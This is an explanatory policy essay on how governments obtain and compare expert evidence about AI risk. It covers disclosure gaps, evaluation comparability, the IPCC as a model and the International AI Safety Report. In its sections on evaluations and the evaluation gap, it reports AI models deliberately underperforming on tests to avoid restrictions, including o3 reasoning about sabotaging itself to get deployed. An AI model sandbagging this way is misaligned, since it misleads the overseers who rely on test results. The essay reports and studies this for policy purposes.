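# Independent expert assessment of AI risk for governments, and how to make the evidence comparable across countries

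## Why governments see different evidence about AI risk

In independent expert assessment of AI risk, people outside the AI companies study what AI systems can do and what harm may follow, and report their findings to governments. They mostly assess general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, are the hardest to assess. A handful of companies build them, nearly all American or Chinese. Every government has to decide what to permit, buy or prepare for, and most must rely on evidence that others produced. Some of it comes from scientific panels, some from AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI and study its risks (their official names vary), and some from third-party evaluators, which are organisations that test AI systems they neither built nor sell.

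Two governments can understand the same model quite differently. Companies do not give every government the same information, few ministries have staff who could check it, and the reports they receive use words and numbers in different ways.

### The information gap

The developer of a model knows what data the model was trained on, which safety problems arose during development and how the model performed on internal tests. Much of this information never leaves the company, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research review to which more than 100 experts contributed. Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy, such as protecting intellectual property or keeping the model secure, but it can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed training data. Outsiders cannot get the information by building a copy, because a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds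 of millions of dollars to develop, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Leading companies also run internal models that are more capable than any they offer the public, so a government that tested every product on the market would still miss the most capable models.

An evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or how it behaves, under stated conditions. Whoever chooses the tasks and conditions strongly influences the result, and for frontier models that is usually the developer. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) found that companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. The law requires some disclosure, but nothing like the independent testing that medicines and aircraft go through. Assessors are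 independent when governments, companies and funders do not control their questions, evidence or conclusions. A developer's tests of its own models are not independent in this sense, even if the developer is honest.

AI companies' published frameworks for handling severe risks leave them plenty of discretion over what they tell governments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to governments. If the company judges that a model has reached a critical capability and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, it "aims" to share relevant information with the authorities, and that information "may" include evaluation results. The company therefore decides both whether the condition is met and what to share. The reviewers gave the company 43% for transparency about evaluation results.

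There are signs that disclosure is getting worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of what developers disclose, gives an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Some of the drop may reflect changes to the index, because the 2025 edition used different indicators and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), acknowledges the change of criteria and reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. The added companies cannot explain Meta's fall, but the new indicators might. A firmer finding is that companies tend to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks with little information about method and little third-party involvement.

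California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have begun to narrow the gap by creating some duty or expectation to report. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers tell outsiders about the capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance of the models they run in-house, but acknowledges that companies might treat any such list as the most they need to do. Such laws and codes mainly serve the authorities in the places that adopted them, and other governments see only what those authorities or the companies decide to publish.

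### The evidence dilemma

Even a government with full access may act wrongly if it acts early, or have too little time to act if it waits for clear evidence. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called this the "evidence dilemma", and the United Nations panel adopted the term the following year.

The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that trend continues and a law takes two years from first draft to entry into force, systems will by then be able to complete such tasks about 11 to 64 times as long as those they could complete when drafting began.

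Rules adopted early can become outdated. Some jurisdictions decided that models trained with more than a set amount of computing power need extra scrutiny. Developers then learned to get better results by letting a model use more computing power while it answers, which a training threshold does not capture. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this as a reason to doubt that such thresholds will keep working.

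*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by contrast, argues that demanding "enough" evidence can itself block necessary action, especially when the existing evidence is biased. Early researchers on the ozone hole, for example, predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction prompted people to look for it. The disagreement is largely about whether the missing evidence will emerge without intervention. If the companies hold most of it, waiting will not produce it, and the case for early rules is strongest for those that generate evidence, such as duties to disclose test methods or report incidents. These rules impose a comparatively light burden if the risk proves small, while a ban or a licensing regime is harder to decide on.

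### How unequal the governments are

Inequality in computing power is the easiest to measure. According to the United Nations panel, the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions produced 35, and institutions elsewhere produced 13.

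Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled the computing shares in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* from public data up to early 2025. They estimate that their dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but believe the distribution is broadly representative. They also note that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, since many owners rent out capacity over the cloud. A small state could in principle run its tests on an American cluster, but it would need money, people to design the tests, and permission to run them in depth on a closed model.

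The panel also reports that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, are not engaged in the major discussions of AI governance. The figure comes from the *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, which counted the parties to seven initiatives between 2019 and 2024, including the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. Only the G7 states took part in all seven, and 118 countries took part in none. The count covers only those seven initiatives, and it predates the UN panel itself, which the General Assembly set up in 2025.

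Technical staff are probably the tighter constraint. The panel judges that even in advanced economies, most governments lack the staff to understand rapid change in AI and adapt their rules to it. Most countries, whatever their income, cannot assess a frontier model themselves.

Evidence produced elsewhere may also not apply to poorer states. Models give unsafe answers more often in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. Good results on an English-language safety test can therefore mislead a government whose citizens will use the model in Amharic or Quechua. Misuse may also differ. The panel's example is an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages, which safeguards designed for other markets may miss.

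### Assessment and evaluation

The evidence that reaches a government comes from either scientific assessments or evaluations. A scientific assessment is a structured expert review of existing research, written for decision-makers. An evaluation tests a particular AI system and produces new data about it.

An assessment is good at showing how strong the evidence for a claim is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for instance, describes robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media, whereas the case for risks from future capabilities relies on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The report cannot tell a minister whether a newly released model is cause for concern, because it appeared in February 2026 and drew on work published before December 2025. An assessment also reflects the biases of the literature it reviews, and research on the impacts of AI comes mostly from rich,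 English-speaking settings.

An evaluation can be as recent as the model it tests, but its results support narrower conclusions than people tend to draw from them. The report calls the difference between test performance and real-world behaviour the "evaluation gap". Part of this gap is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. A model may pass a multiple-choice exam by using shortcuts, or because the answers were in its training data. In one experiment, researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

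Evaluations give stronger evidence that a model has a dangerous capability than that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a simulated network, testers know it can do so in at least that setting. If it fails, it may lack the skill, or the testers may not have done enough elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or settings to get a model's best performance before measuring it. Models have also underperformed on purpose in experiments, and they increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A government that reads "no dangerous capability found" should want to know how thoroughly the testers looked for one.

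### What it takes for two findings to be comparable

Findings from different places or times are comparable if they mean the same thing and can therefore be set side by side. Comparability can fail at four levels. In a hypothetical example that illustrates all four, the interior ministry of a rich northern country and the communications ministry of a small island state each receive a report on the same AI model. The northern country's report rates the model's cyber risk as low, while the island state's report rates it as high.

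Experts can use the same term to mean different things. The northern experts use "cyber risk" to mean the chance that the model discovers previously unknown software flaws, while the islanders' experts use it to mean the likely damage to local banks from all kinds of intrusion and fraud. Their assessments could differ and both be right. Real documents also differ in their terms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "systemic risks" for those that arise from widespread use of AI across society and the economy, while the EU's AI Act uses the term for general-purpose models that pose risks of large-scale harm.

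Two governments might both measure how well the same model breaks into computer networks, but use different tests. One government's team might set short puzzles, while the other's contractor runs a long simulated break-in. A score of 60% on one test has no fixed relation to a score of 60% on the other.

Two teams can give the same model the same puzzles and still report different scores if they test it under different conditions. Suppose the model has a one-in-five chance of solving each puzzle on any single try. The northern team allows one try and reports a score of about 20%. The island's contractor allows ten and counts a puzzle as solved if any try succeeds. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, so the contractor reports about 89%. The language of the prompts, the tools available and the state of the model's safeguards can also change a score.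 Scores also vary by chance, and handling that variation takes statistics.

*The same scale of uncertainty.* Both reports conclude that serious misuse within a year is "unlikely". The northern experts follow a table in which the word means less than one chance in ten. The island's contractor had no table and meant roughly one in three. Calibrated language is meant to prevent this confusion by giving each term for probability or confidence a fixed, stated meaning.

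Countries can run different tests, and the island may have excellent reasons to care about its banks. But both ministries need enough detail in each report to see where the two differ, and they often lack it. The United Nations panel found no comparable evaluation standards across jurisdictions.

### How to judge scientific advice

Evidence can be comparable across countries and still go unused. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) examined why some scientific advice on the environment influences decisions and some does not, using cases that ranged from aquifers in the American Great Plains to fisheries in the North Atlantic. It identified three standards, which *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) presented to a wider readership. Information is credible if the user finds it scientifically plausible and technically adequate.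 It is legitimate if the user regards the process behind it as unbiased, fair and attentive to the values and concerns of those it affects. It is relevant, which the paper calls salient, if it bears on a choice the user has to make. Because users judge all three for themselves, the same report may satisfy a finance ministry in Europe but not one in Africa.

Advice has to be sufficiently credible, relevant and legitimate, but steps that help with one of these can hurt another. If officials help to set the questions, the answers will be more relevant, but outsiders may suspect political influence. If scientists exclude officials, they protect their credibility but risk answering questions nobody asked. Wider participation makes a process fairer, but it can also slow the work or make it less useful to a particular audience. Sometimes one step helps with all three, as when scientists from developing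 countries contribute knowledge that was missing. Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues (2013), in *Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy*, found similar tensions in two workshops and eight interviews with people who work between science and biodiversity policy. One was between speed and quality, since faster advice leaves less time for review. That tension is likely to be severe for AI because the field changes so quickly. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the United Nations for a bloc of 134 developing countries, also describes a fragile balance between political legitimacy and scientific credibility.

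Heink, Marquard and colleagues (2015), in *Conceptualizing credibility, relevance and legitimacy for evaluating the effectiveness of science–policy interfaces*, call these three concepts hazy. Dunn and Laing (2017), in *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*, interviewed more than seventy policymakers and concluded that the three standards mainly reflect scientists' perspective. These criticisms are good reasons not to turn the standards into a scorecard, but the standards are still useful as questions to ask an advisory body.

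Evidence about AI risk should also meet a fourth standard: states with few resources can use it. A government with a handful of technical staff and no frontier developer at home should be able to understand a finding, check it and act on it. Evidence can be relevant to people who cannot use it, as one of the cases in Cash and colleagues shows. In the Pacific, a dedicated centre worked with local water managers, farmers and emergency officials to turn El Niño forecasts into predictions for particular islands. Southern Africa had no such centre. Farmers there got the forecasts late and did not know how to interpret them, although a coming drought was highly relevant to them. A small ministry is in much the same position when an AI evaluation takes a well-staffed institute to interpret and the developer's permission to repeat, unless others share their staff and access with it.

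## The climate and biodiversity panels as models

People who propose an international body to assess AI often point to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a model. Two United Nations bodies set it up in 1988, and 195 states are members. The IPCC does no climate research of its own. In each assessment cycle it recruits several hundred unpaid scientists to review published research, and its member governments negotiate the wording of the summaries. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), founded in 2012, does similar work on biodiversity.

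### How the IPCC makes a report

In each cycle the IPCC publishes three main reports, on the physical science of climate change, its impacts and ways to limit it, and then a synthesis. The IPCC's rules of procedure (2013) divide the work on a main report between governments and scientists as follows:

1. Governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's elected leadership nominate experts for a meeting that drafts an outline. Governments then decide whether they want the report and agree its scope, outline, schedule and budget.
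2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. An elected committee of the working group in charge of the report chooses among them. Each team should include at least one author from a developing country, and normally two or more.
3. The authors write a first draft, mainly from peer-reviewed research. Where a scientific disagreement has significant support on both sides, they have to describe the competing views.
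4. Outside experts review the first draft. Governments and experts review the second, and each government sends a single set of comments. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.
5. Governments comment once more on the Summary for Policymakers, then meet to approve it line by line. They consult the lead authors to keep it consistent with the chapters.
6. Governments accept the full report without going through it line by line.

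"Approval" means that governments have agreed on every line of the summary, while "acceptance" means only that they find the chapters comprehensive, objective and balanced. The authors remain responsible for the chapters. After acceptance, they may make only minor edits and changes that bring the chapters into line with the approved summary, so wording that governments negotiate can enter the chapters.

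According to *Politics of approval*, a scholarly account of the process, governments struggle most visibly over the text in the approval session, but they start trying to shape a report much earlier, when they elect the leadership and approve the outline. In the current cycle, for example, the experts' draft outline had a long heading about moving from "unabated fossil fuels" to electrification and clean energy, but the revised heading was just "Energy transitions", according to Science|Business' *Viewpoint*.

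Quartz's *The world's top climate negotiators can't end a meeting* describes one approval session, which ended two days late. Finland suggested stating that fossil fuels are the root cause of climate change, and Saudi Arabia opposed this. China tried to remove a statement of how far emissions must fall to keep warming to 1.5°C, but did not object to the same statistics in a chart.

IPBES shares most of this design. Its member governments also help set the questions, review drafts and approve summaries, while experts assess the evidence and write the reports. The clearest difference is speed. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an IPBES assessment takes three years and an IPCC cycle takes six to seven. Many IPBES assessments cover a single subject, such as pollinators, which probably explains part of the gap.

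The IPCC used to work faster. Its first cycle took 21 months, from November 1988 to August 1990, according to dates in the *Q&A* on the current standoff by Carbon Brief, a climate news site. The sixth took almost seven and a half years, partly because of the Covid-19 pandemic and a record number of reports.

### Fixed words for uncertainty

Hundreds of authors from different disciplines have to express doubt in the same way. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, gave them two scales. One is for likelihood, the probability that something has happened or will happen:

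| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so a reader who sees "likely" knows that the probability is at least 66% but not how much higher. "Unlikely" is just as broad, so the experts at the two ministries in the earlier example, who both wrote "unlikely", could have followed the IPCC's table and still meant quite different probabilities.

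The second scale is for confidence, which is how far the authors trust a finding. The IPCC's *Technical Summary* describes confidence as a qualitative judgement, based on the evidence and on how well it agrees. Authors can place a finding on a grid with three levels of evidence (limited, medium or robust) and three of agreement (low, medium or high). Confidence runs from very low to very high and rises with both, but no formula turns a position on the grid into a level of confidence. Authors might have middling confidence both in a finding based on a single undisputed study (limited evidence, high agreement) and in one based on many good studies that contradict one another (robust evidence, low agreement). A government would want to know which case it faced, because more research of the same kind would help in the first and might not in the second.

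Likelihood and confidence can also vary independently. Anyone can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. A report on AI might give a probability for some event while admitting that the evidence for it is weak.

### How readers understand the words

A scale of this kind only works if readers understand the words as the authors meant them. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested this with 25 samples of lay people across 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read statements that used the IPCC's terms and estimated the probability each one conveyed. The study compared the IPCC's usual format with one that printed the numerical range beside the word.

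With the usual format, people gave probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, reading "very likely" as less probable and "very unlikely" as more probable. Printing the numbers brought their estimates closer to the official meanings and helped them tell the terms apart. It also made readers of different languages interpret the terms more similarly, which matters most for comparability. The pattern was much the same in every sample.

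*Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers' interpretations differed much more from the IPCC's definitions than British readers' did, and also varied more from reader to reader. A government that translates a report can therefore change how readers understand its findings, even if the translator makes no mistakes.

These participants were members of the public. Officials who work with IPCC reports may do better. Verma, Howgego and Padma asked IPCC authors for their reactions. N. H. Ravindranath saw no reason for change, because policymakers from 195 countries had attended the launch of a report and none had seriously objected to the terms. The lack of objections is weak evidence, since people who misread a word rarely know it. Another author, Shreekant Gupta, thought the IPCC should consider the study carefully. Budescu (2016) later advised the IPCC to let authors print a narrower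 range where the data support one, for example "likely (65%–75%)". Narrower ranges would also address the problem that the standard terms are broad.

### Who takes part

For the current, seventh cycle, the IPCC chose 664 experts from 3,771 nominees. It reports that 51% come from developing countries and countries in transition, up from 44% in the sixth cycle. Tandon (2025), in *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, counted authors by workplace and found that 42% work in the global South, the highest share for any set of IPCC assessment reports. By citizenship, half the authors are from the global South. The choice of measure matters for capacity because a Kenyan scientist at a British university may know Kenya's problems well, but the experience of writing the report builds up a British institution. Scientists have told Carbon Brief that applying through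 an institution in the North is often easier.

Averages also hide large differences between regions. Africa as a whole has about 70 authors, while Britain alone has 59. Nominations depend on governments, whose policies can change. American institutions supplied 74 authors in the sixth cycle and 55 in the seventh, after the Trump administration disrupted the usual federal nomination process.

Participation requires more than authorship, because governments must also comment on drafts and attend meetings. Before the IPCC met online in December 2026, more than 30 African countries warned of unreliable electricity and internet connections. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting quotes Hamid Abakar Souleymane, a negotiator from Chad, who said that fewer than ten African countries were able to take part. In-person meetings can overrun, and a delegation of one or two people is poorly placed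 to negotiate through an extra day and night. A meeting in Hangzhou, China, in February 2025 finished more than 30 hours late, according to IISD's *IPCC agrees working group report outlines, no decision on delivery timeline*.

### The standoff over the timetable

The December meeting took place because governments could not agree when to publish the seventh cycle's main reports. In every earlier cycle they had settled the schedule within two years. This time they failed at six meetings in a row, the last in Addis Ababa in October 2026.

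The dispute is about whether the IPCC should finish all three reports before the next "global stocktake", a five-yearly review of progress under the Paris climate agreement, concludes in late 2028. Dozens of countries want this, including small island states such as Vanuatu. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been the most vocal in asking for a slower schedule. They argue that researchers in developing countries need more time to publish work that the IPCC can cite, and that governments with few staff need more time to review the drafts. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports from inside the meetings, noted that governments on both sides cited the inclusion of developing countries as a reason for their position.

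Kari de Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that there is clearly obstruction, since some countries benefit if the reports are late, but that some of the points about inclusion are legitimate. Negotiators in Addis Ababa reduced seven possible schedules to four (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*). Two of the four would deliver all three reports by October 2028, and the other two would delay at least one until 2029.

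Some governments then also objected to budgets that seemed to favour a particular schedule. The IPCC's secretariat cannot spend the funds it already holds without an agreed budget, so much of its work could have stopped at the end of the year. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported that on 4 December governments agreed a partial budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had earlier said that publishing everything by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026, so some of the reports will probably miss the stocktake.

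### Proposals for an "IPCC for AI"

Several prominent people called for an AI version of the IPCC in 2023. According to VOVWORLD's *EU chief wants global expert panel on AI*, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed one to the European Parliament and hoped it would allow a fast, coordinated response. That October, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) suggested a panel to assess and validate the scientific evidence on AI. Its seven signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Mustafa Suleyman, who now leads AI at Microsoft.

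*We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, published on Suleyman's website, calls for an "independent, expert-led body" to tell governments what AI can do and predict what is coming. Experts also write the IPCC's reports, but governments commission them, help choose the authors and negotiate the summaries. A panel without this government control could work faster and more freely, but governments would have less reason to treat its findings as their own.

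Later proposals dealt with that choice more directly. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued that no single body could meet every need. Broad participation, it said, wins political support but slows the work, while relying strictly on peer-reviewed research excludes the newest information, which companies hold. It therefore recommended periodic UN reports that deeply involve member states, alongside other efforts. While governments were negotiating the UN's AI panel, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, sought a design that balanced rigour and legitimacy. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) would have researchers lead through one of their main conferences, because international AI summits do not put scientists at the forefront and have less prestige among them.

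The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, rejects the model altogether. Its *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* calls the IPCC's assessments "supposedly authoritative". Readers who share that view will see little to gain from copying the IPCC, but the analogy also has problems for people who admire it.

### How well the analogy holds

The main attraction of this model is government ownership, since a government that has agreed to every line of a summary cannot easily dismiss it later. Bill Hare, who heads the research group Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief that IPCC authors took part in the first global stocktake and pushed back when countries made doubtful claims. He said this helped establish that national pledges fell far short of the 1.5°C goal. De Pryck cautions that the stocktake is a political process and that science does not translate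 directly into it.

The arrangement also benefits small states. A small state receives the same report as the United States or China, may comment on the drafts and has a seat when governments approve the summary, all without needing its own laboratory or any company's permission. A common scale of likelihood and confidence would also help, since two ministries reading about different AI risks could at least tell which one the experts thought more probable.

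The most obvious objection to this model is that it is slow. At the rate of progress that the United Nations' AI panel cited, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete would double ten to eighteen times during a six-year cycle. Outside review accounts for little of that time. The IPCC's rules normally require at least six weeks for the first round of review and eight for each of the other two, or 22 weeks in all. A body with a narrower scope could probably keep all three rounds and still report every year or two, if governments agreed quickly on that scope. The standoff over the climate panel's timetable is a reason to doubt that they would, especially where the findings could affect a country's leading companies.

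Access to evidence is harder to fix. Climate scientists can measure sea temperatures without oil companies' permission, but much of the evidence about frontier models is held by the firms that built them. The IPCC lets authors use unpublished material only if reviewers can see it too. An AI panel with the same rule would have to leave out much of what companies know, but without the rule, governments would be approving findings that nobody outside the companies could check. The panel could ask companies to show reviewers their records in confidence, but it would need the companies' consent or a law requiring them to do so.

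The science of AI risk is also younger, and its practitioners have less experience of working towards a common position. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* acknowledges that most AI researchers have never worked on scientific consensus and that they disagree widely on many subjects. The IPCC's method can still be used, because its grid has a place for limited evidence and low agreement, and a government can learn something from an honest statement that confidence is low. Probabilities are harder to estimate for AI misuse, which has no good equivalent of the long records and physical models available to climate scientists. The IPCC's definitions, quoted by GreenFacts, allow likelihoods to rest on expert judgement. An AI panel would have to rely on such judgement much more often, so its numbers would deserve less trust than the same numbers in a climate report.

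Any panel, testing institute or company could adopt the scale without government approval by printing a probability range beside the word "likely". Government approval requires the long negotiations that have delayed the climate reports, and the UN's AI panel, which reports every year, does not use it.

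## The International AI Safety Report

Independent scientists write the *International AI Safety Report*, and their chair decides the final wording. Governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but they do not approve the text. The first version did not have to wait for an approval session, and it appeared about six months after governments asked for it.

### From Bletchley to the 2026 edition

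At the international AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, thirty nations agreed to develop an independent report on the risks and capabilities of frontier AI, according to the UK government's official page for the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair the report. He now also co-chairs the United Nations' AI panel. When the UK government published the report's guiding principles, it said the IPCC was one of the models for them.

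An interim version by 75 experts came out in May 2024, in time for a second summit in Seoul. Bengio (2024) acknowledged in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that many important issues had been omitted or covered only briefly because of the short deadline. He had also excluded companies to avoid conflicts of interest, although they produce much of the relevant research. He invited them to submit evidence for the next version. Ninety-six experts contributed to the full report of January 2025, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese developer Zhipu reviewed it.

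By the autumn of 2025 the team had concluded that one report a year was too slow, and it began publishing shorter "Key Updates" between editions. The first Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published in October, covered new capabilities. It reported, for example, that the length of software tasks leading systems could complete with a 50% success rate had grown from 18 minutes to more than two hours within a year. A second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) followed in November and covered safeguards and risk management. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the number of companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled that year, but it was uncertain how well the frameworks worked.

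The second full edition followed on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India. It has 220 pages and 1,451 references.

### Who has the last word

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gives the chair the final decision on the report's scope, writers and wording. These rules, which date from February 2024, applied to the first report and were due for revision before later ones, but the 2026 edition still gives the chair "ultimate responsibility".

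More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts, and three groups then commented on a combined draft: the expert advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of companies and civil society organisations. The writers used the comments where they thought it appropriate. The IPCC publishes its review comments, but the 2024 rules do not require anyone to publish the comments on this report. A government may therefore have no way to find out how the writers responded to, for example, OpenAI, one of the 18 industry reviewers.

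The panel consists of nominees from countries invited to Bletchley, together with the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. Governments have nominated people from different backgrounds. For the January 2025 report, Kenya and Saudi Arabia chose officials, Brazil and Chile chose academics, and Japan chose Hiroaki Kitano of Sony. The panel gives technical feedback but cannot veto any of the report's text.

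When panel members disagree, the chair and the secretariat look for a consensus, and if that fails the chair decides. Members then see a near-final version and may ask for their remaining objections to appear in a footnote or an appendix. The interim report has a page headed "Differing views", with two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. He found the tone "excessively negative" and feared that policymakers would conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. Neither full edition lists such a page in its contents, perhaps because nominees agreed with the text, dropped their objections or had them recorded in footnotes.

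Britain provides most of the administrative support. Of the 14 secretariat staff named in the 2026 edition, nine work at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The UK government describes its contribution as operational support and gives no figure for the cost. The British state owns the copyright but publishes the report under an open licence, so any ministry can copy or translate it without paying.

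### How the report serves different governments

Each full edition covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them. In the 2026 edition, the section on each risk begins with a box of key information and later discusses recent changes, gaps in the evidence, ways to reduce the risk and the difficulties policymakers face. An official who follows only cyberattacks can read just the seven pages on them.

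Common definitions prevent some misunderstandings. The report counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of molecules, as general-purpose AI because scientists can adapt such models to many tasks. A reader who took the term to mean chatbots would misunderstand the discussion of biological weapons, which includes concerns about these scientific tools.

The report's rules forbid policy recommendations. Governments that disagree about regulation can therefore accept the same text, and China, the European Union and Saudi Arabia all have nominees on the panel. The section on cyberattacks, for instance, explains that the methods attackers use to find software flaws also help defenders, and leaves governments to decide what to restrict. A large ministry can turn that explanation into policy options, but one with two technical staff may still need an adviser.

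The UK government published the executive summary of the 2025 edition in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. The 2026 edition adds four scenarios for 2030, which the OECD developed and which range from stagnation to faster progress. They help governments plan for several futures when experts cannot agree on one.

The rules also allow high-quality sources that have not been peer reviewed, so the writers can use company documents and recent preprints. As a result, some of the most important findings come from the companies whose products the report assesses.

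### Biological weapons in two editions

The section on biological and chemical weapons shows how the report handles a severe risk with incomplete evidence. The two full editions drew on three kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and laboratory advice | Evaluators preferred plans from OpenAI's o1 model to plans by experts with PhDs 72% of the time | OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at solving problems with virology protocols |
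| Practical help to novices | No published tests of how well novices do laboratory work with AI instructions | One study found substantial help with stand-in tasks; earlier studies found little or none |
| Effect on the overall risk | The evidence "suggests" that AI amplifies the risk | "Substantial uncertainty" about how much AI adds |

The evidence of capability became stronger between the editions, while the conclusion about risk became more cautious. These are compatible because someone who wants to make a weapon still has to obtain materials and equipment and carry out difficult procedures, and a model's score on a written test is weak evidence of whether a novice would succeed.

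An uplift study measures this more directly by comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Few such studies exist, partly because a realistic one might break national security laws or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore set harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, such as growing low-risk bacteria. The 2026 edition criticises the earlier studies for small samples and possibly unrepresentative participants. Only one study found substantial help. The edition cites the same document for that study and for Anthropic's decision to release its Claude Opus 4 model with stronger safeguards, so the evidence seems to come from a developer. The edition calls for larger studies to confirm the result.

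The 2025 edition noted that such studies are also hard to compare because they define "novice" and "expert" differently. A novice may be any member of the public or a person with a degree in a relevant subject, and an expert may have a new doctorate or decades of experience. Some studies do not define the terms at all. Two governments could therefore read that AI "helps novices" and assume quite different numbers of potential attackers.

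The climate panel's calibrated language attaches probabilities to words such as "likely", but neither edition's section does. Readers learn what kind of study supports a claim and what evidence is missing, which is often more useful than a poorly supported number. However, they cannot tell whether the writers consider a biological attack more probable than, say, a severe cyberattack.

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released models with additional safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that they had no definitive evidence that their models had reached the relevant danger level, but treated them as if they might have. Governments also have to make decisions before the evidence is definitive, and they have less information than the companies.

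### The evaluation gap

Because of the evaluation gap between test results and behaviour in use, a system can look more or less capable in tests than it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives examples of both errors, and a government needs to know which one affects the results it is using.

Tests often make systems look more useful than they are. In one study, models that pass medical exams gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. The first Key Update cites research in which scores fell by as much as 65% when researchers rephrased the questions. It also describes signs that models had memorised part of a popular programming test. Up to 35% of the text overlapped word for word, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other tests. Later models score far higher, but that does not remove this kind of error.

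Tests can also understate how dangerous systems are. Outside researchers reportedly gave some models better tools after release and found greater hacking skills than pre-release tests had shown. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. o3's written reasoning in one such test included the question "Should we purposely sabotage ourselves to get deployed?"

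A health ministry buying an AI system should therefore assume that the system will do worse in the clinic than in the test. An agency worried about hackers should assume that a determined attacker will get more capability out of a model than the testers did. The report supports both assumptions but gives no formula for the size of the correction, and there may not be one that holds across models.

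### Disputes about scope

The report covers only general-purpose AI, so it excludes, for example, a system built solely to screen welfare applicants. Bengio defended this choice in the interim report but admitted that the variety of AI systems makes any boundary hard to draw.

The 2026 edition is narrower still, concentrating on "emerging risks" at the frontier and dropping the 2025 edition's treatment of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio explains in the foreword that rigorous analysis is especially valuable at the frontier because uncertainty is highest there, and that the UN panel can cover the broader questions. This division of labour is sensible if the UN panel does cover them, but it moves the report further from what Seoighe asked for in 2024.

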